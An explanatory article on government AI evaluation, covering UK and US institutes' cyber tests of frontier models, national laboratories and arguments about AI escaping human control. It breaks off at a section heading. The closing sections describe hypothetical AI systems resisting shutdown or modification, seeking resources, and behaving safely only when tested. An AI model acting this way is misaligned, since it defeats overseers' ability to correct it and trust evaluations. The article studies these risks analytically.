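# Government-Funded Evaluation of Advanced AI and the Role of National Laboratories

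## Evaluations, national laboratories and public sponsors

Government-funded evaluation of advanced AI is planned testing of what the most capable AI systems can do, tend to do, or can be made to do, and of the harm that could follow. It usually covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these. Since late 2023, several governments have set up their own bodies to test them. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American body is part of the Commerce Department and has had three names, the latest being the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The United States also has 17 national laboratories under its Energy Department, most of them decades older than the AI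 industry.

The "super intelligence" in CAISSI's name means the same thing as "artificial intelligence". In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one because it "more appropriately captures the promise" of the technology, according to the order reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order gives the new term the existing statutory definition of AI. Researchers, however, use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI far more capable than people.

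### One evaluation from question to decision

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Expansión's *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno* (2026), the company withheld the model because it was good at finding security holes in software. Outsiders disagreed about how significant this was, and the British government wanted a check that did not rely on the company's claims. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says UK AISI had to determine whether the model was a meaningful step change in AI's cyber capabilities and, if so, exactly where the risk was.

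That is too broad to test, so evaluators narrow it with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how, and against what target. In this case, the attacker already has access to a company's network and leaves the model to attack it unattended. Real attacks of this kind involve a sequence of dozens of steps across many machines and can take skilled people days or weeks.

The institute could not let a model attack a real company, so it used two proxies, measurable tasks that stand in for a danger nobody can test directly. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time by having a model break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The second, "The Last Ones", is a simulated corporate network with a 32-step route from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20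 hours. The model works alone in both, so neither measures uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's success at a task compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Measuring uplift would require comparing people who use the model with people who do not.

Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which made the evaluation possible. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to reach full takeover on "The Last Ones", doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

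Ten attempts is a small sample. With three successes, a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 11% to about 60%, so the evidence that the model can succeed is much stronger than any estimate of how often it does. The score also depends on how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, each attempt may use. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million, and performance was still improving at that limit. Stephenson Harwood slightly overstates the comparison with earlier models by crediting the institute with running the same tests since 2023. The institute describes a series of progressively harder tests, and its chart of expert-level results goes back only to models from August 2025.

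The institute's report concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers declined to say how it would perform against a well-protected target. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of that network, so its skill with industrial systems remains unknown.

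Within days, on 15 April, the minister Liz Kendall published an open letter to business leaders, which Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported. She cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before, and asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly and rehearse their response to an attack. Some evaluations have a threshold, a result set in advance that triggers a safeguard or decision. The institute published no threshold with this evaluation, so ministers decided for themselves how to respond to the score.

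### Who can do which step

A developer can carry out the whole sequence itself, including deciding whether to release a model. Everyone else depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that both companies would keep new models from UK AISI, which would have been Anthropic's second refusal in a month. By 1 December the institute was publishing results for two OpenAI models, so OpenAI's refusal either lapsed or never covered all of its models. Developers also control which version of a model testers receive. To find out the most a model can do, testers need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and the public never gets that version.

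Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that anyone could run a copy. A week later, UK AISI and its American counterpart published the results of a joint test. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model averaged 17 steps of "The Last Ones" and completed the takeover once in ten attempts, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Although the model had already been released, Moonshot's hosting limited the testers to a selection of their usual cyber tests.

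Government AI institutes are set up to handle the middle of the sequence, which involves turning an official concern into a test, negotiating access, scoring and reporting. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A national laboratory becomes necessary when an evaluation requires classified knowledge. For example, to test whether a chatbot gives real help with a nuclear weapon, somebody has to judge its answers, and the people who know the right ones hold security clearances and are not allowed to discuss them.

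A sponsor can set the specification and have contractors do much of the technical work, such as building a simulated network or supplying people who know how attackers operate. Non-profits and universities can do the same work, either for a government or on their own initiative. According to NIST, CAISI and the non-profit OpenMined have signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research with a US federal laboratory. One of the benchmarks in the Kimi K3 test, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, came from Carnegie Mellon University.

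None of these testers can compel the final decision, which is made by a minister, a company, or sometimes a purchasing office. For example, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to help evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy.

A sponsor is whoever pays for research or controls the access it needs. By that definition, the Mythos test had two sponsors: the British government, which paid the testers, and Anthropic, which gave them access to the model.

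### National laboratories and measurement institutes

The US government owns nearly all of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories but uses its own employees to run only one, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. For each of the others, it hires a contractor to employ the scientists and manage the site. The contractor may be a university, a company or a partnership of several. These 16 laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are run by contractors for a government sponsor and face limits on the work they may take from anyone else. The arrangement is meant to give the government a permanent staff of specialists whom it can pay and manage outside civil-service rules.

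When Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), they put the number of scientists, engineers and researchers in the 17 laboratories at more than 40,000. They were arguing for a large AI programme at the department, and the committee later replaced the text that contained the figure, so it is better treated as a rough estimate. Three of the laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. Much of the case for involving laboratories in AI testing is that these three have knowledge they are not allowed to publish.

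Seven of the laboratories also have dedicated AI testbeds, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE*. These experimental computing systems range from a single processor to hundreds of linked machines, and the department keeps separate systems for open, controlled and classified data. Staff use the testbeds for red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. The department calls the testbeds "a neutral platform", but it also designs chips with AMD and tests hardware for several other suppliers, so its neutrality towards the industry has to be justified case by case.

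The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a different kind of institution. Congress founded it in 1901 to oversee measurement, and The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) lists among NIST's achievements the atomic clocks that keep official US time and the country's data-encryption standards. Britain's National Physical Laboratory and France's Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE) are its equivalents. They maintain the reference standards for units such as the second and the kilogram, and firms use them for calibration and testing. Despite its name, the National Physical Laboratory is much closer to NIST than to Los Alamos. Measurement institutes produce methods that others can repeat with the same result, whereas weapons laboratories produce judgements about particular dangers, which often only a few officials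 will ever read.

CAISI is part of NIST, but its duties go well beyond measurement. They include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and NIST (2026) lists tracking competition with China among the centre's focus areas. The Commerce Department has no laboratory like the Energy Department's to support this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes creating one as an FFRDC, arguing that no existing federal body has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the job. For now, the centre relies on other agencies. In November 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*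 (2024) lists ten national laboratories among the members, along with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

### Three kinds of risk

Officials and researchers justify all this testing by dangers of very different sizes, and they do not always say which one they mean.

An existential threat is a danger of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example from AI is a lasting loss of control, in which a system acts against its builders' intentions and nobody can ever correct or stop it. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic listed "existential risk to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale.

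A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's power and water for weeks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has said the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

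A national-security risk is a danger to a state's ability to defend itself, keep its secrets and continue governing. One example is a backdoor, a hidden means of access, in a foreign AI model that government offices have adopted. CAISI's duties include looking for such backdoors. Risks are classed as national-security risks by who is harmed, regardless of scale, so a stolen file can damage national security even if it hurts no one else. A catastrophe in one country is nearly always a security problem for that country too.

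On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken through "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building as its hardest test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that the models succeeded the first time the institute used the test, with no human defenders in the network and the usual safeguards off. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 worth of tokens.

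In response to the score, the NCSC warned that some British business networks might now be exposed and told organisations to disconnect anything that did not need internet access. The warning follows from the score only if attackers will obtain a model this strong without its safeguards. OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter safeguards.

People worried about catastrophe can cite the same five hours, but they must also assume that a power station's control systems would be compromised as an office network was, and that the operators could not quickly restore service. "Zero Energy" imitates a research company's network, so it tests neither assumption.

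The result also reached the debate about human control. TRT Haber reports that officials had shared it with Prime Minister Andy Burnham before he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", in remarks published in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The gap between the test and the conclusion is widest in this debate. A test in which people switch off the safeguards and tell a model to attack is evidence of what the model can do. An argument for an existential threat also needs reasons to think that a system would act that way against its operators' wishes, that they would fail to stop it, and that the failure would be permanent.

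### Timeline, 2023 to October 2026

The institutes have changed names often enough to confuse readers of older documents, but their work has changed less. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the American institute's main role as "more or less the same" after its first renaming.

- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which gives the Energy Department work on testbeds and risk assessment.
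- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park; Britain and the United States each announce an AI Safety Institute.
- **20 November 2024:** The US institute announces the TRAINS Taskforce.
- **18 December 2024:** The two institutes publish a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1 model.
- **20 January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **February 2025:** The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
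- **3 June 2025:** The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- **Late 2025:** The international network of institutes drops "Safety" and becomes the AI Security Institute's "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science".
- **April 2026:** UK AISI publishes its test of Claude Mythos Preview.
- **May 2026:** CAISI agrees terms for testing models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
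- **29 September 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" the official term for AI.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI; CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* has the new name by 12 October.
- **4 October 2026:** President Trump announces a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

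## Why governments pay to test advanced AI

Governments' reasons for paying to test advanced AI are spread across a summit declaration, a departmental strategy, laboratory briefings and papers by laboratory staff. Most of these texts also ask for money or promote a programme. Five arguments recur in them, but officials seldom state all their premises, so readers have to infer some of the steps.

### Only people with clearances know the answers

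1. An AI model's answers could help somebody build a nuclear weapon.
2. Telling a useful answer from a wrong one takes knowledge that the government keeps secret.
3. Only cleared staff, many of them at the weapons laboratories, have that knowledge.
4. So the government has to pay those staff to judge the answers.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) comes closest to an official statement of this rationale. The department writes that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has developed a red-teaming capability to learn how a model could aid a terrorist group or a state that is starting a nuclear weapons programme. The department does not claim that only cleared staff could do this work, but that conclusion is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons, because publishing the answers needed to grade a model's responses would reveal the dangerous knowledge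 itself.

The objection is that if the NNSA reports that a model gives no useful help, outsiders cannot tell whether the test was careful. A second cleared team could repeat the test at another laboratory, and the government could publish how often the two teams agreed, but the public would still have to trust one part of the government to check another.

The argument is also easy to extend to areas where it is weaker. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, a 2026 executive order requires a small group of national-security officials to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills. Models above a classified threshold become "covered frontier models", a term with no public definition, and the government asks participating developers for access to them for up to 30 days before release. Premise 2 is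 much weaker for cyber skills because many people without clearances know how to break into computers, and UK AISI published its scores for Claude Mythos Preview without revealing how to carry out an attack.

### Companies should not mark their own work

1. A company gains when a test result lets it release a model.
2. Good shared tests also benefit competitors who paid nothing for them, so each company will spend too little on them.
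3. So somebody with no model to sell should pay for part of the testing.

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report the US State Department commissioned from the small firm Gladstone AI, argues that developers have an incentive to invest in capabilities "at the expense of safety and security". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) similarly wrote in a briefing that effective solutions for AI safety and security had "yet to emerge from commercial companies".

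The governments at Britain's 2023 summit took a slightly different position in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. This assigns testing to the same companies that, under premise 1, are not to be trusted. The case for a government laboratory therefore needs a further premise, that a company's own report is not enough.

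One objection is that the laboratories work with these companies. The U.S. Department of Energy lists a partnership in which Los Alamos installs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, and "AI Jam Sessions" in which laboratory staff try companies' models early. Such partnerships can create a conflict of interest even though the laboratories are publicly owned. The objection weakens premise 1 more than premise 2, because a laboratory on friendly terms with OpenAI may be a poor judge of OpenAI's models but still build a test that every company can use.

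### Machines that others lack

1. Some tests need big computers, isolated networks or industrial equipment.
2. National laboratories already own these, and universities and most agencies do not.
3. So it makes sense to pay the laboratories to do the tests.

As of September 2025, the Energy Department ran the world's three fastest supercomputers. It also has a testbed at Livermore where staff look for weaknesses in AI models meant for the energy system.

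Jason Pruet, then director of Los Alamos's National Security AI Office, drew on history to make this argument in an interview with the laboratory's magazine, *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025). He cited Vannevar Bush, who directed American scientific research during the Second World War and held, in Pruet's paraphrase, that government should keep the frontiers of knowledge open to everyone, as it had once kept the frontiers of exploration open. After the war, physicists needed particle accelerators that no university could afford, so the Atomic Energy Commission paid for them. Pruet sees AI in the same position. A typical university might have 50 or 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while Los Alamos's Venado supercomputer has 2,500, which the laboratory's university partners can use. He warned that if the country leaves the work to private industry, it could become "a very different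 country than the one we've been in".

Pruet's figures compare Venado with universities. The laboratories compare poorly with companies, and he acknowledged that industry is "so far ahead" that he considers partnership the only possible path. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, mention talks between Microsoft and OpenAI about a $100 billion computer. Writing a month after the department had publicized its three fastest machines, they also complain that the national-security establishment can make little use of the most powerful models, partly because it lacks the computing infrastructure.

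Computing power may not be the national laboratories' main advantage in evaluating AI. Testing a finished model takes far less of it than training one, as GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 run through "Zero Energy" suggests. The laboratories' isolated networks, specialised equipment and records of past nuclear tests are harder to replace. However, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* proposes using the nuclear test data to build new models, and lists AI evaluation separately.

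Bush's principle also sits awkwardly with the argument about clearances. It supports shared machines and published results, and a classified evaluation offers outsiders neither.

### Surprise by a rival

1. AI could let a rival find a new weapon, or a weakness in existing defences, much sooner than planners expect.
2. Nobody can predict such discoveries without trying to make them.
3. So a country that wants warning has to run the search itself.

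Generous, Cook and Pruet give the fullest version of this argument. They write that defence planning assumes weapons programmes and science advance at the same pace. Weapons programmes are slow. The US Navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

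AI, they argue, has sped up the second clock. They imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who has to forecast three later results from the rate of progress at the time:

- **Protein structures:** the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold would have arrived in the 2070s.
- **Weather simulation:** faster hardware alone would not have matched the 45,000-fold speedup of the AI model FourCastNet until 2045.
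- **New materials:** at about 2,500 stable compounds a year, researchers would have needed more than a century to find the nearly 400,000 that one AI project reported.

These are simple extrapolations in fields where AI did unusually well. They are good evidence that expert forecasts can fail badly, but weak evidence of how fast weapons science will advance.

In the authors' example, six experts, each paid $20,000 a month, together come up with one promising idea a year for breaking a code, so each idea costs more than a million dollars. The authors estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. On these figures, an automated attempt costs a few million times less than a human idea, so it can be worth making even when its chance of success is tiny. This works only for problems whose solutions are cheap to check, and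 an attempt with no chance of success still wastes money.

They conclude that current US defence plans alone cannot preserve security. Nobody has a theory of what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer might discover, and "without trying ourselves it is not possible to know". They want the NNSA laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science" to look for new military technology and run evaluations to anticipate how adversaries will use AI.

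The paper also discusses loss of control, describing a rogue AI as a possible "state-level" threat. Retaliation might not deter such an AI, since it may not share the motives that make people fear punishment. The paper calls for response teams prepared in advance and for monitoring, including a machine, cut off from other networks, on which staff could study rogue behaviour. It acknowledges that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term.

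The paper reports no known AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but says this silence "should not provide comfort" because a rival would hide one. That is true, but it makes the argument very hard to refute, and an argument that no evidence can count against can support a budget of any size. Its authors also have a stake in whether the argument is accepted, because two Los Alamos offices, including the National Security AI Office, funded the paper, and the laboratories would get the factory.

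A worse problem is that a factory that looks for weapons in order to warn about them will sometimes find them. A rival that hears of the factory then has the same reason to build its own. The authors concede that another of their proposals, preparing many different means of retaliation, could start "a destabilizing arms race", and the same worry applies to the factory. Pruet had told Dickman that he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with treating AI as a traditional arms race and that managing the risks might require new international agreements. Others at the laboratories sound less troubled. Bremer's *A National Security AI Platform*, a set of slides from Livermore, calls for "enduring national advantage". The Hoover Institution (2024) published a proposal for allies to assess AI threats together, on the grounds that the talent, chips and money behind the leading companies come from many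 countries.

A government can get some of the warning more cheaply by testing existing models, including foreign ones, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. These tests do not require anyone to invent a weapon, but they would not reveal a secret programme.

### Experience with the bomb

1. Advanced AI may be dangerous on the scale of nuclear weapons.
2. The national laboratories have looked after nuclear weapons for about 80 years.
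3. So they are good places to look after the dangers of AI.

Livermore's 2024 briefing cites the laboratory's "high-stakes mission to steward critical technology". The Washington Times (2024) introduced the AI security centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee by recalling the laboratory's part in building the atomic bomb and, in its own words, called AI what "some see as a new, equally existential threat". In November 2025 a White House order launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI at the national laboratories, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

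Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows Livermore, writes that people near the site have lived for decades with "contamination and federal secrecy", and that classified data and proprietary software will make the laboratory's AI work even harder to review. The group is complaining about the use of AI in weapons work, which is different from testing AI for danger. But its complaint still counts against premise 2, because the institutions that kept the warheads secure also polluted the ground and kept quiet about it.

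The comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly sound. Government laboratories designed the bombs, and the law kept the designs secret. In CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, research intern Jacob Wentz points out that frontier AI came out of private companies and that commercial incentives shaped it more than strategic interests did. An evaluator examining a chatbot has only the access its developer agreed to give, whereas a weapons physicist has the drawings of the warhead. A full test of a chatbot's nuclear weapons knowledge therefore requires both the laboratory, which knows the right answers, and the company, which controls the model.

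AI models are also easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and hard to make, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them. Generous and colleagues accept that openly released models are close behind the best commercial ones and that the United States cannot control what other countries release. Training a new frontier model is harder to hide than copying one, because it takes many advanced chips. Harris and colleagues rely on this when they borrow the term "breakout" time from nuclear policy. They use it to mean the time needed to train a model from scratch that equals the best available, and they sketch rules meant to keep it at 18 months for a model like GPT-4.

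The laboratories' most useful experience for AI evaluation is probably their work judging warheads through simulations and partial experiments, since the United States no longer explodes warheads to test them. AI evaluators face a similar task when they must estimate the risk of a catastrophe from proxies. But weapons physicists have a mature theory and records of real explosions. Pruet said of AI that "we have no predictive ability" to tell what ten times more computing power would produce.

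Bringing AI and nuclear technology together creates another risk. Wentz warns that someone who breaks into a laboratory's systems to steal a company's AI secrets could look like a spy probing nuclear systems, and that the United States might retaliate far more harshly than the theft deserved.

### Extinction, catastrophe or competition

The official documents differ a good deal in how bad a future they describe.

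| Document | Whose view | Gravest danger named | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The governments that agreed it | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Misuse and problems of control |
| Livermore briefing, 2024 | The laboratory | Unsolved safety and security problems | Stewardship of critical technology |
| Gladstone report, February 2024 | Its three authors | Human extinction | Weaponisation and loss of control |
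| Energy Department strategy, October 2025 | The department | AI help with a nuclear weapon | American leadership in science, energy and security |
| Los Alamos paper, November 2025 | Its three authors | Threats to the survival of society or the nation | Military surprise |
| Los Alamos factsheet | The laboratory's government-affairs office | Harm from adversaries' use of AI | A "pivotal race to gain advantage" |

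Of these, the Bletchley Declaration has the broadest backing. According to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to it. *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, published by ADS, reports that they mentioned catastrophe and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They did not mention extinction, and the UK Government's published text opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities".

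The Gladstone report goes furthest and carries the least official weight. The State Department commissioned it in November 2022 from a firm of four people, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, and DailyAI puts the cost at $250,000. After talking to more than 200 people in government, industry and research, the authors proposed a new agency to license advanced AI, a liability law, public money for safety research and an international body to monitor compliance. They also wrote that the timing and degree of the risk are "highly uncertain" and that some of their recommendations may be flawed.

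The first page of the Gladstone report carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and "do not reflect" those of the State Department or the US government. Readers of the press coverage could easily miss this. TIME's headline was *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, but the report's executive summary mentions extinction only in a footnote, which defines "catastrophic risks" as events "up to and including" human extinction. That definition covers both extinction and lesser catastrophes, which other writers treat separately, so "catastrophic" may not mean the same thing in the report as it does in the Declaration.

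In its strategy, the Energy Department uses "catastrophic" even more narrowly, for what might happen if one of its own AI projects failed. The Los Alamos factsheet, written to win support for a national AI programme, is about winning a race. Generous and colleagues take a graver view, but they judged that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten society's survival.

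One Los Alamos text gives extinction as one of several reasons for investing in AI. A question-and-answer box under the Pruet interview describes existential risk as "the doomsday scenario" and calls threats to jobs, privacy and security "far more likely", then says that all of these risks factored into the laboratory's decision to invest.

Since then, elected politicians have taken up the question of extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was gathering senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Officials can pay for testing without agreeing with him. Four of the five arguments hold equally well if the worst outcome is a stolen weapon design or a long power cut. The fifth, which compares AI with nuclear weapons, requires only that AI could cause a catastrophe.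 Whether AI could end humanity matters more for deciding how much to spend and how much risk to accept while the tests are still poor.

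## Could AI escape human control?

The argument that machines could take control from people is older than the AI industry. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, trace it to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its best-known form. Critch and Krueger restated it for AI researchers, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, put probabilities on its steps. Their versions differ, but the main line is this:

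1. People will build very capable AI systems that carry out long plans.
2. Training can give some of these systems aims that nobody intended.
3. Resources and continued operation are useful for most aims, so such systems will tend to seek them.
4. Some of these systems could overcome human resistance.
5. People would never regain control.

An "aim" here is whatever a system's behaviour reliably works towards. The argument does not depend on a system having feelings or disliking anyone, and people misusing AI is a separate danger.

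### Systems that make plans

Carlsmith, who wrote his report while working for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, worries about systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is accurate enough to show what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He estimated a 65% chance that building such systems would be possible and affordable by 2070.

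Critch and Krueger instead ask whether an AI technology is "prepotent", meaning that it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that nobody could stop or reverse the change, even if every living person agreed to try. A prepotent system could be less intelligent than a person in most respects. A virus can kill a far more intelligent host by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

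Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, doubts that today's methods will lead to such systems. Language models learn by predicting text, and he argues that they lack a proper model of the physical world and cannot plan reliably, so making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence. If he is right, the argument will not apply until someone invents a new method. But the premise does not depend on any particular design, and LeCun himself has proposed building machines that plan with a world model, which would bring them closer to Carlsmith's definition. His objection is mostly about when such systems will arrive. It also looks weaker for software than for the physical world, now that GPT-6.2 Astra has broken through the simulated "Zero Energy" network.

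Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build planning systems at 80%. Most of his remaining doubt came from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised programs could do the work instead. AlphaStar, for example, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, carries out clever plans inside the game, but those plans would not carry over to anything else. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed with Carlsmith that it would be excellent news if systems this limited could do the hardest engineering, but he did not expect that they could.

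### Aims nobody intended

In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an example of a machine that follows its owner's instructions exactly when the instructions are wrong. A factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum output and goes bankrupt because the plant keeps making bottles long after anyone wants them.

A system can also fail to follow its instructions. Developers use machine learning to find a system that scores well on some measure of its behaviour, but they neither choose nor fully understand the aims it ends up with. Two systems could behave identically in training and then very differently in a situation that training didn't cover. Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, has some sympathy for the view that writing a rule against taking over the world is easy but getting systems to obey rules is hard. He wrote the post when he was about to join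 Anthropic to help write the rules for its Claude models.

His 2021 estimate was more hopeful than this might suggest. A system has to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, and developers can limit those. He gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still looked attractive to use. He expected ordinary testing to catch many problems, unless a system was successfully pretending to be safe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. Such a system might behave well only during tests, in which case much of the evaluation that governments pay for would be worth little.

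Bostrom supports this premise with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object that his argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that AI could outthink humanity, it means general intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. In the claim that intelligence can go with any goal, it means only skill at reaching a given goal. They argue that a system with only this narrow skill might never outwit humanity, and that a generally intelligent one might drop a foolish goal. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) name Müller and Cannon's paper as one of the few scholarly attempts to argue systematically against the existential-risk view.

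Carlsmith replies to the second half of this in his report. If somebody programs a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not lead it to conclude that winning is better, even once it has learned what people mean by "good". Being able to question a goal does not give a system a reason to abandon it. Carlsmith's version also needs only the narrower sense of intelligence, because a system good enough at strategy, science and persuasion is dangerous whether or not it can reflect on its goals.

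Still, the orthogonality thesis is only the claim that a brilliant system could have a terrible goal. How likely such a system is depends on what training produces, which researchers have to test by experiment.

### Why power would be useful

Suppose a company tells an AI system to find a better battery material, and the system pursues only that aim. More computing time lets it check more materials, and money pays for laboratory work. It won't find the material if somebody switches it off or gives it a different aim. So the system has a reason to acquire computers and money and to avoid being switched off or changed, although nobody told it to do any of this. Much the same reasons would apply to almost any other aim, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

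For Carlsmith, a loss of control differs from an ordinary industrial disaster because an AI system that seeks power would work against the people trying to contain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread.

Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, that this confuses intelligence with a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because evolution favoured it, and nobody has to build it into a machine. The objection does not apply to the battery example, because that system has no such drive and seeks power only as a means to another goal.

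Power can be useful to an AI system without being worth the risk of seeking it. A system that will achieve its aim by this afternoon has little use for power next year. One that operators watch closely may lose more from being caught than it could gain, and developers can train against the most obvious kinds of power-seeking. The claim that AI systems will seek power is therefore most convincing for systems with long-term aims and some chance of getting away with it, and nobody knows how common those will be.

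Critch and Krueger start from human fragility instead of relying on this premise. People need oxygen, liquid water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines already work under the sea and on Mars. A prepotent technology would by definition change the planet in ways that nobody could stop, and many possible changes would eventually remove something people need to live. Any one of those changes is unlikely, but there are many of them. They compare an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system to an arbitrarily chosen planet, which would almost certainly kill a human visitor.

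The comparison is vivid but a bit unfair, because developers wouldn't choose a system at random, and they would need breathable air as much as anyone else. Critch and Krueger accept that the danger depends on how much care developers take, but they don't say how much would be enough.

### Overcoming resistance

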